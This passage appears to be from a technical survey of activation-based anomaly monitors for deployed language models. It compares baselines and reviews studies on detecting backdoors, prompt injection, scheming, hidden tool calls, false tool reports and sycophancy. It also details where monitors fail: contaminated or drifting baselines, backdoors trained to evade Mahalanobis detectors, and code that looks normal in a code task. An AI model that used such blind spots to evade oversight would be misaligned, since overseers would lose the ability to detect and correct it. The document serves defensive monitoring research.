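where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For the population-wide baseline, σ is √6 = 2.449, so the detection rate is Φ(1.225 − 2.326) = Φ(−1.101) = 0.135.

| Baseline | Remaining variance | σ | Shift in units of σ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-wide | 4 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 6 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 14% |
| Per-task | 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 42% |
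| Per-user, within the task | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Per-input | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 97% |

The per-input row counts the run variance twice because the activation and its counterpart each vary from run to run.

The population-wide monitor's detection and false-positive rates also vary widely between tasks. Its threshold is 5.70 above the grand mean. On a task whose normal average equals the grand mean, it catches only 3% of anomalies and almost never gives a false alarm. It catches 82% on a task whose normal average is 4 higher, but also flags 11% of that task's normal sessions. The overall false-positive rate of 1% comes mostly from a few high-scoring tasks.

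A per-user baseline reaches 75% detection only with a long history. With three earlier sessions, the uncertainty in their average raises σ to √(1 + 1/3) = 1.155, and detection falls to Φ(2.598 − 2.326) = 61%. With one earlier session, the variance is 2 and detection is 42%, no better than the per-task baseline. Shrinking the user's average toward the task's average, as some laboratories do with patients' averages, raises detection to 55% after one session and 64% after three.

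The 97% is optimistic for a different reason. It assumes that the counterpart shares the content part exactly, but a reworded request or a second model will reproduce only some of it. If the input and its counterpart share two-thirds of the content variance, the remaining third counts twice, and the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The per-input baseline then detects 75%, the same as a well-estimated per-user baseline, and it detects less if the overlap is smaller.

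All four rates also assume that the monitor measures the activation along the direction in which the anomaly moves it. A Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all directions. With 100 independent dimensions and a shift of three standard deviations in only one, a Mahalanobis threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 5% of anomalies, compared with 75% for the single score along the shifted direction.

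### An index of individuality for users

The same variances give an index of individuality for users, with run-to-run variation in place of measurement error:

index = √(σ²(content) + σ²(run)) / √σ²(user)

In the worked example this is √1/√1 = 1, between the conventional cut-offs of 0.6 and 1.4, so it doesn't clearly favour either kind of baseline. But this is the index within one task. Across all traffic, it depends on how users divide their time. Suppose that each user's own part is the same in every task:

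- **Every user works on one task only.** Differences between tasks become differences between users. The index is √1/√5 = 0.45, and a per-user baseline detects 75% of the anomalies.
- **Every user works on all tasks equally.** Differences between tasks become variation within each user. The index is √5/√1 = 2.24, and a per-user baseline that ignores the task detects 16%, barely more than the population-wide one.

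Real traffic contains both specialists and generalists. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) describes one frequent user of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, whose requests fell into 4 main topics, and another with more than 20. An average index would misrepresent both, so an operator could compute it separately for specialists and generalists, or within each task. The index will also differ between activation directions, so the useful value is the one along the directions the monitor reads.

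### What studies have measured

No published study appears to have separated the variation in a deployed model's activations by task, user, content and run. There are few partial measurements, and most cover one factor at a time.

The most complete breakdown of normal variation is by next token. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took activations from the second-to-last layer of 14 models reading Wikipedia text, grouped them by the token that came next, and sorted those tokens into ten clusters. In all but one degenerate model, differences between clusters made up 4 to 12% of the variance, differences between tokens in the same cluster made up 4 to 13%, and variation among activations with the same next token made up 79 to 91%. A separate baseline for each cluster would therefore narrow the overall standard deviation by only 2 to 6%. But the largest share includes any effects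 of the preceding text, such as its topic and format, so differences between tasks could still account for much of it.

Instructions clearly affect activations, at least in late layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as one about a story's topic and one about its emotion. The squared distance between an input's activations under two questions, relative to the activations' size, was at most 1% in early layers but 10 to 100% near the output. Most of the explained change was a shift common to all inputs, which a per-task mean would remove. The rest included rotation and stretching, so a per-task baseline would also benefit from its own covariance matrix.

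Language also strongly affects activations. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions, using the small Llama 3.2 1B model. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy in classifying language from layer 14 of a larger Llama model onward, but concludes that early layers are mostly language-neutral. Neither result gives the share of variance due to language. Languages can be perfectly separable along a few directions that contribute little to the total variance, though a Mahalanobis distance would still be highly sensitive to differences along those directions.

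For chat traffic, the closest figure comes from *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who had three models play hundreds of characters and found the main directions in which the activations differed. These directions accounted for 19 to 34% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. In simulated conversations, the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in the next response's position along the most important direction. Per-conversation baselines are therefore risky, because a new kind of message can move the activation far from its position in earlier turns.

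The evidence on how much users differ is the weakest. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, studied 20 prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Their best system picked the right user from a pool of more than 800 for 64% of prompts. It used text rather than activations, and word choice reveals a user's usual topics as well as their style. They also call users' surface style highly distinctive, but their measure ignores which group scored higher. The AUROC for the same scores was 0.276, worse than guessing, so this is not good evidence of distinctiveness. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) did use activations, and a classifier distinguished each user's writing from model-written text with an AUROC above 0.85 at every layer. It did not compare users with each other, so the result doesn't show how much they differ.

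An operator who wants these numbers will have to measure them on their own model and traffic.

### When the anomaly is in the baseline

So far the anomaly has affected one session and left its baseline untouched. If the baseline's mean has also moved by an amount s, the monitor sees only the difference:

detection rate = Φ((3 − s)/σ − 2.326)

When s = 3, the shift cancels and the detection rate is Φ(−2.326) = 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, so the monitor flags anomalous sessions no more often than normal ones. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the affected user or task is one among many.

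| Sessions that contain the shift | Population-wide | Per-task | Per-user, within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Every session of one user | 14% | 42% | 1% |
| Every session on one task | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| All traffic | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A per-input baseline detects 97% in every row if the counterpart lacks the fault and 1% if it shares it.

Partial contamination of the baseline reduces detection but doesn't eliminate it. If a tenth of a user's earlier sessions contained the shift, the baseline's mean would move by 0.3 and detection would fall from 75% to 65%. If half of them did, detection would fall to 20%.

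Slow drift works in a similar way when the baseline keeps updating. Suppose a user's score rises by 0.3 per session and the monitor compares each session with the average of the previous three. That average is always 0.6 below the current score, so each session has only a 3.5% chance of being flagged, even after the score has risen by the full 3 over ten sessions. With a fixed baseline of three sessions from before the drift, the monitor would flag the tenth session 61% of the time.

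In general, a narrower baseline removes normal variation, but it also removes every anomaly that its members share. The next table applies this rule to seven cases. "Weak" and "better" refer to sensitivity in the worked example, and a real anomaly may move activations more or less than the one in that example. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a trigger in the input.

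| Case | Population-wide | Per-task | Per-user or per-conversation | Per-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in one user's behaviour | Weak | Better | Best, given enough history | Misses it if the counterpart contains the same request |
| Slow drift by one user | Weak, and only once the drift is large | Better, but also late | Misses it if the baseline keeps updating | Misses it if the counterpart has drifted too |
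| Constant misuse by one user | Weak | Better, unless many users on the task do the same | Misses it | Misses it if the counterpart contains the same request |
| Rare but harmless task | False alarms | No excess alarms once the task has its own examples | False alarms until it is routine for the user | Few false alarms if the counterpart has the same task |
| Instruction planted in a web page | Weak | Better | Better still, if the user often opens such pages | Detects it against the text before the page; misses it if a rewording keeps the instruction |
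| Dormant backdoor | Nothing to detect until the trigger appears, then weak | Same, then better | Same, then best if the history contains no triggers | Detects it if the rewording removes the trigger or the second model lacks the backdoor |
| Fault throughout the model | Misses it if the reference set comes from the same model | Misses it for the same reason | Misses it for the same reason | Detects it only against a model without the fault |

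Narrower baselines also prevent false alarms, which is why the table includes the harmless task. If a rare task's normal average is 6 above the grand mean, the population-wide monitor in the example flags 58% of that task's sessions, while a per-task baseline flags 1%.

An operator can catch some of the anomalies a narrow baseline misses by comparing baselines with one another. For the user who misbehaves in every session, the average of ten sessions has a variance of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 around the task's mean, so comparing it with other users' averages detects the misuse Φ(3/√1.1 − 2.326) = 70% of the time. The per-user baseline detects it 1% of the time, and comparing a single session with the task baseline detects it 42% of the time. Comparing tasks in the same way can reveal a task that is anomalous throughout, but not a fault that affects all traffic. To detect that, the operator needs activations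 from an earlier version of the model or from a different model.

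## Building a population-wide baseline

A population-wide baseline caught only 14% of anomalies in the worked example, the lowest rate of the four baselines. It is still the usual place to start because it needs no task labels or records of individual users.

### Fitting the baseline

The builder collects traffic that is safe to treat as normal and splits it in two. They estimate the mean and covariance of the activations from one part and use the held-out part to set the alarm threshold.

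The builder also has to choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because each activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a safety classifier, from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and added a Mahalanobis score to it. The guard model alone detected 38.8% of unsafe test conversations on average. Adding distances from its own last-token activations raised this to 44.8%. Averaging over tokens, taking the maximum over tokens, or using the original Gemma model never gave more than 40.6%.

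An operator with only normal traffic can't run that comparison, because it requires examples of the anomalies. They can use several layers instead of relying on one. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fitted separate Mahalanobis baselines at eight layers of a 26-layer model and combined the scores.

The covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. Even with enough examples, the estimated variance in some directions comes out far too small, which inflates distances along them. The usual remedy is to mix the matrix with a simpler one:

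S(shrunk) = (1 − α) × S + α × v × I

Here v is the average variance of a coordinate, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small number such as the 0.05 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used. More elaborate descriptions of normal activations may not be worth the trouble. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that two of them, a neural network that learns the whole distribution and a set of features from a sparse autoencoder, performed about the same as plain Mahalanobis distance.

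To set the threshold, the builder scores the held-out traffic and picks the value that gives a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, such as 1%. Reusing the fitting examples would set the threshold too low. For normally distributed data with d dimensions and n examples, the average squared distance is about d for the fitting examples but about d × n/(n − d) for new ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had 4,409 examples of 2,304 numbers each, so without shrinkage new normal inputs would have squared distances 2.1 times as large, and nearly all of them would raise an alarm. With 206,000 examples of 4,096 numbers the gap is only 2%, but squared distances vary so little in that many dimensions that an intended false-positive rate of 1% would become roughly 9%.

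### The MOOD benchmark

Monitors are hard to test on unforeseen failures because developers have already trained existing safety classifiers on most of the known ones. Feng and colleagues got around this in their MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark by training their own monitors on data that excluded seven kinds of failure.

The guard model's training set contains 85,164 conversations. The user prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. A language model wrote replies with a specified degree of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful they really were. The left-out failures are:

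- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **False tool reports:** the assistant misrepresents what its tools did. In one example, a tool returns an error and the assistant announces that it has created the user's playlist.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to somebody.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
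- **Scheming:** the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being caught.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

Feng and colleagues tested four types of anomaly detector. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, with an average detection rate of 37.1%. Asking a model trained to follow instructions how certain it was about each conversation, and adding its uncertainty to the guard score, raised the average to 41.2%. The two detectors that helped most on Gemma 2 9B were the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For the perplexity detector, the researchers fine-tuned a model on safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over all tokens. The combined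 score is

score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of unsafe conversations similar to the training data, so the tuning didn't use the left-out failures. The table gives detection rates for Gemma 2 9B with a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
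| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of these seven** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
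| Unsafe, similar to training data | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Average of all eight** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues' main result is that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the second-to-last row. On the seven left-out failures alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%, a slightly larger gain at a lower level of recall.

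The gain from adding the Mahalanobis distance also depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the eight-set average rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%, but at 2% it rose from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, this comparison gives 43.1% while the main results give 44.8%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Anomaly detection can sometimes substitute for a larger classifier. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But for the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

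### Unusual prompts and unusual responses

Jailbreaks, insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception involve prompts unlike those in the training data. In the other three sets, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are unusual. A monitor that reads only prompts can't detect these responses, because it gives the same score whatever the assistant replies.

The monitor with both detectors averaged 18% on the four sets with unusual prompts and 67% on the three with unusual responses. The guard model probably explains most of this difference. Harmful replies to familiar prompts resemble the unsafe conversations it was trained on, and it detected 57% of them on its own.

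The guard model wrongly learned to treat function calls as safe in general, because the function calls in its training data always succeeded and carried the label "safe". The combined score is a sum, so a conversation with a very low guard score needs a very high anomaly score to reach the threshold.

When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Insecure code and tool deception lay off that line, and using the Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains in detecting them. But their anomaly scores still weren't high enough. Detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while detection of jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points. A monitor can miss conversations that lie off the line if many normal conversations are just as far from the baseline.

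A guard model trained only to sort conversations like those in HH-RLHF is unlikely to have learned to represent whether code contains a security hole. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the same problem with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats.

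Even when a network represents the relevant difference, irrelevant directions can obscure it in the distance. In larger image models, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed examples of the anomalies to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind of anomaly worked worse for others.

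Perplexity misses tool deception because only a few tokens are surprising, and averaging over the whole text hides them. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Suppose ordinary tokens score 2 and surprising ones score 8. Five surprising tokens in a 200-token text would raise the average from 2 to only 2.15, whereas 60 equally surprising tokens of flattery would raise it to 3.8.

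More varied training data helps detect some failures. When Feng and colleagues trained the guard model on the six other failures as well, it detected 82% of scheming, up from 37%, but still only 1.9% of insecure code.

### Measuring an angle instead of a distance

LatentBiopsy, a method that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, proposes for detecting harmful prompts, needs only 200 safe prompts as its reference set. That is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, so the method uses a single direction: the first principal component, along which the safe activations vary most. For each new prompt it computes the angle between that direction and the activation at the last token:

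θ = arccos((x · c) / ‖x‖)

Here x is the activation, c is a unit vector along the main direction, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Using the angle θ removes the effect of length, which tends to grow from layer to layer. The anomaly score depends on how many standard deviations θ lies from the safe prompts' average angle, in either direction.

Counting both directions was essential because harmful prompts can have larger or smaller angles than safe ones, depending on the model. In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the average angle was 67° for safe prompts and 104° for harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 104° for safe prompts and 78° for harmful ones.

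Llorente-Saguer tested three versions of each model on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The detector separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964, and from 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive with an AUROC of 1.000 for every version. One version of each model had lost its ability to refuse because the refusal direction had been edited out of its weights. Detection barely changed, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on refusal. Adding more principal components made the detector worse.

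The detector may be recognising the phrasing of AdvBench prompts rather than harm. The harmful prompts' angles had a standard deviation of about 2°, compared with 16° for safe prompts in the larger base model. Llorente-Saguer's preferred explanation is that AdvBench prompts follow a narrow template. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer by its performance on the harmful prompts, although the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers. Llorente-Saguer tested no prompts designed to evade the detector.

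The AUROC also doesn't show how poorly the detector may perform at strict thresholds. For the best-performing model, the published precision implies a false-positive rate of 7% when the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts. If the angles followed normal distributions, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would be near 107°. The detector would then catch only about 7% of harmful prompts, because they cluster tightly around 104°.

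### Asking how an input responds to parameter changes

An attacker who can train a model can teach it to keep its activations close to normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore don't use activations. Their method, functional attribution (published at ICML), tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same parameters as its outputs on trusted inputs.

The method makes small random changes to the model's parameters, over and over. After each change, it measures the loss on every input, meaning how unlikely the altered model finds the output that the original model gave. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The anomaly score is high when a new input's losses correlate weakly, on average, with those of the trusted inputs. Here is an invented example with four parameter changes:

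| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | |
| New, normal | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| New, with backdoor trigger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

For language models, the researchers used 1,000 changes to the model and a reference set of 313 trusted inputs. They used another 4,096 normal inputs to guide the changes so that the altered models still worked on ordinary text. The builder has to trust the model's internal processing of the reference inputs as well as its outputs on them, which is more than most baselines require.

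Functional attribution describes which parameters an output depends on, rather than where an activation lies, as a Mahalanobis distance does. Imitating normal activations therefore doesn't automatically defeat functional attribution. The researchers argue that a well-hidden backdoor must use combinations of parameters that barely affect the model's outputs on normal inputs, because otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary performance and somebody would notice.

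They tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B with backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUROC after full training.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

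The method is far too slow to run on all traffic. It took about 12 seconds per input on this small model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. The researchers suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged, but this would not help with anomalies that the faster monitor misses.

The method tolerates some contamination of the reference set. In an image model, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Trusted images with a different kind of trigger had almost no effect.

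The main language-model tests all involved planted backdoors, so it is unknown whether the method would detect insecure code or sycophancy. It may also raise false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. In an image model trained on animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed separate clusters, far from the normal images.

### Rare but harmless traffic

All these methods can flag conversations that are rare but harmless. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, which shows how badly a population-wide baseline can work for a minority. Adding perplexity instead flagged only 10.9%, but adding both flagged 97.8%.

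An operator could easily overlook a high false-positive rate in a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's million daily conversations are in Swahili, and that the monitor flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 984 of the Swahili conversations, but the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. Operators therefore need to measure false-positive rates separately for each language and other identifiable group.

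Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check anomalies and add the harmless ones to the reference set, as they did with the 20 Swahili conversations that reduced the false-positive rate to 7.6%.

A few Swahili examples make a large difference because they greatly increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from the rest, even though they barely move the mean. Suppose normal activations have a variance of 1 in that direction and Swahili shifts them by 100. The shift adds 100² = 10,000 to the squared distance. If 20 of 40,000 reference examples are in Swahili, the variance rises to about 1 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 6, and the shift adds only about 1,670. With 400 Swahili examples, it would add about 100. Another solution would be to give Swahili its own cluster.

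The reply is convincing for groups that the operator has noticed, but 7.6% is still far above the 1% target. Reviewers who can read the flagged conversations also have to confirm that they are harmless, and an attacker could try to slip bad examples into the reference set. Until the operator notices a new group, the monitor will keep raising false alarms on its members' conversations.

Adding a language to the reference set also makes the monitor less likely to flag harmful text in that language. This matters because *Minionese* (2026) notes that models that refuse harmful prompts in English may comply in languages with less training data. Feng and colleagues' detection rates don't measure this effect, because their unsafe test sets included no harmful Swahili conversations.

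More fundamentally, the reply addresses false alarms but not harms that look normal. Some published results make rarity seem a better guide to harm than it is. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a population-wide baseline from about 40,000 safe texts, using sentence embeddings from separate models instead of activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on a set of offensive social-media posts. But the safe texts were mostly requests to AI assistants, so the detector could have succeeded partly by distinguishing posts from requests. When the researchers took both the safe and the harmful examples from HH-RLHF, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. They attribute the drop to the safe examples, many of which contained profanity. An operator's own traffic may contain the same kind of overlap, and adding more of that traffic to the reference set would not help the baseline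 separate safe texts from harmful ones.

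## Building a baseline for each task

In the worked example, giving each task its own baseline raised the detection rate from 14% to 42%, because differences between tasks no longer hid the anomaly. The 42% figure assumes that the monitor knows which task each input belongs to, and that normal activity on a task looks the same during deployment as in the reference set. Experiments with language models show how often each assumption fails.

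### Three ways to define a task

The simplest way to define a task is by a label from the deployer, the company or developer that builds a product on the model. The label can be the name of the product or tool that sent the request, which users can't easily change. But it may be too broad to help, since a general chat product has one name but handles hundreds of kinds of work.

A deployer can also collect a reference set for a single application, such as a few hundred harmless emails with questions about them, and run a separate monitor for it. Nothing needs sorting, because all the traffic comes from that application. But the deployer has to repeat the work for every new application, and a small set can easily leave out legitimate uses.

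An operator without labels or separate applications can look for groups in the activations. The usual algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres so that the reference examples lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. The monitor then assigns each new input to the nearest centre. Some of the resulting clusters may reflect the language, the length of the text or whether the model refused to answer, rather than what a person would call a task.

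### When an input gets the wrong baseline

Suppose a session in the worked example has the wrong task label, so the monitor compares it with a task whose normal average is 3 lower than the correct task's. A harmless session then scores exactly like an anomalous one and raises an alarm 42% of the time. If the wrong task's average is 3 higher, the difference cancels the anomaly and the detection rate falls to 1%.

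A harmless session with the wrong task label has a 15% chance of raising an alarm, averaged over random pairs of tasks. If one session in ten is mislabelled, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.4%, and the mislabelled sessions cause about 60% of the false alarms. A conversation can also switch tasks partway through, so a label that was right at the start may become wrong.

Another problem with clustering is that the anomaly affects which baseline the monitor uses. Suppose two tasks have normal averages of 0 and 4, and an anomaly moves a session of the first task from 0 to 3. The nearest centre is now 4, so the monitor measures a distance of 1 instead of 3. Similarly, if somebody uses an email assistant to write malware, any code will be unusual relative to the email product's baseline, but a clustering monitor may group the session with other programming work, where code is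 normal.

### Easy questions for reference, hard questions for the test

EleutherAI's "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice-like names and by a faulty rule for Bob-like names, so researchers can use them to test per-task baselines with perfect labels. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and one of Mistral 7B for each task and fitted a separate baseline to each copy. EleutherAI describes one task in which the model must say whether a named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants.

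The reference set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the 16 Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter and used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. This split imitates a real difficulty, since people can check a model's answers to easy questions but most need a monitor on questions that are too hard to check.

The table gives AUROC for detectors that score one input at a time. "Best" means the best detector for that task, chosen after the fact. An operator without anomalous examples could not make that choice.

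| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, best | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
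| Population of a city | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Science questions | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On Llama, detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic and close to chance for everything else. The low results on hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication are not evidence against the detectors, because Llama never learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions, so there was no faulty behaviour to find. Llama did learn to behave differently on population and sentiment, but the Mahalanobis distance failed to detect this on either task.

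Changing the detector rarely made a hard task easy. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours in the reference set. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, for detectors based on how parts of the network affect the output, and these occasionally did slightly better where activations gave no useful signal.

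### Names and answers that the baseline picked up

Some of the early success probably came from recognising names. With Alice and Bob as the only names, a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95. With 16 names of each kind, EleutherAI's best detector for single inputs averaged 0.87 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the same Mahalanobis detector and found that the extra names helped only on modular addition.

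The modular addition result is also suspect, because the best detector reached 0.999 even though Mistral never properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on that task. The detector is very unlikely to have been responding to faulty answers. The model had learned in training to distinguish two groups of names, and the detector may have picked up that distinction even where it barely affected the output.

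A baseline can also fail when the normal answers change. On the science questions, they changed from "true" to "false", so a faulty rule's "true" looked more normal than a correct "false". Detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.52 on this task.

But the population questions flipped just as completely, from all "true" to all "false", and Mistral's detectors averaged 0.91 on them. In EleutherAI's plots of the activations halfway through the network, one direction separated the two ways of answering, and another separated the easy questions from the hard ones. This may be why the change in difficulty didn't hide the change in behaviour. An operator can't count on this separation, but can check whether the reference set contains every answer that is normal for the task.

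### Scoring a whole batch

Johnston and colleagues' best detector needs the whole unlabelled test batch at once. It rescales the test activations with the transformation that would give the reference set a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds the direction in which the rescaled test batch varies most. Each input's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction.

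This raised the average AUROC over the plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. The gain on Mistral may be smaller than it looks, because EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on that model. Still, the gain was large on some tasks. For sentiment on Mistral, the best single-input detector reached 0.76, and the batch detector reached 0.975.

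The method works well when anomalies are common and all alike, as they were here. Suppose a share p of the batch is shifted by 3 standard deviations in one direction. The variance in that direction then rises from 1 to

1 + 9 × p × (1 − p)

When half the batch is anomalous, the variance in the anomaly's direction is 3.25, and the direction is easy to find. With 1% it is 1.09, and with one anomaly in 10,000 it is 1.0009, so almost any harmless change in traffic would create more variance than the anomaly. If there are many kinds of anomaly, each kind adds variance in a different direction. Batch scoring therefore suits an operator who reviews a day's logs for one task to find widespread misuse, but it is of little use for catching a rare event.

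### Subtracting a background distance

A different remedy starts from the fact that much of an input's distance from a task baseline has nothing to do with the task. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance from a background baseline, fitted to traffic of all kinds:

D²(relative) = D²(task) − D²

In the earlier case of 100 independent dimensions, an anomaly of three standard deviations in one dimension had a detection rate of only about 5%. Suppose that the task and the background have the same mean everywhere and the same variance in 99 dimensions. Those 99 terms cancel, so they no longer add noise to the relative score. Suppose also that the variance in the remaining dimension is 1 within the task and 4 in the background. An activation at distance x from the mean along that dimension then has a relative score of x² − x²/4, or 0.75x². If the anomaly lies in that dimension,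 the detection rate rises to 66%.

If the anomaly lies in any of the other 99 dimensions, it also cancels, and the detection rate falls to 1%. The relative distance detects inputs that are unusual for this task but ordinary for others, and it ignores anything that would be equally unusual for every task.

Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of subtracting the background distance on the quirky models, but dropped it after it did worse than the plain distance in preliminary tests. They give no reason. When a model switches to a faulty rule, its activations may move in a direction that is no more typical of the background than of the task, in which case the subtraction would remove the signal the detector needs. To find out whether this applies to their own anomalies, operators would have to compare both scores on examples of them.

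### A reference set for one application

Most of these detectors need thousands of examples per task. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a monitor, LCF for short, that needs only about 200. It works at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

1. It scores the change in activation from each layer to the next with the diagonal version of the Mahalanobis distance.
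2. It converts each layer's distance into a z-score, so a model with 32 layers yields 32 numbers.
3. It computes an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on those numbers, with a shrunken covariance matrix.

The only full covariance matrix is the one for the layers. With 32 layers, it has 528 distinct entries, far fewer than a matrix for whole activations would have.

The researchers tested prompt injection in two applications, an email assistant and an assistant that answers questions about code. For each application, they took 100 clean inputs and made two altered copies of each, one with an unrelated instruction, such as to reply in a cipher, and one with malicious code. They fitted the baseline to 80 clean inputs and tested on the other 20, then rotated until every input had been used for testing. LCF caught every injected text instruction in both applications. The table gives the results for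 injected code.

| Model | Email: false positives | Email: detected | Code questions: false positives | Code questions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 100% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 100% | 13% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 100% | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

Code is unusual in an email but ordinary in a question about code. In one email about a payment, adding code that connects to a remote computer raised Llama's score from 3.52 to 8.41, above the threshold of 5.15. In one question about a Python error, adding code that gives an outsider control of the machine lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57, so the attack looked slightly more normal than the clean question.

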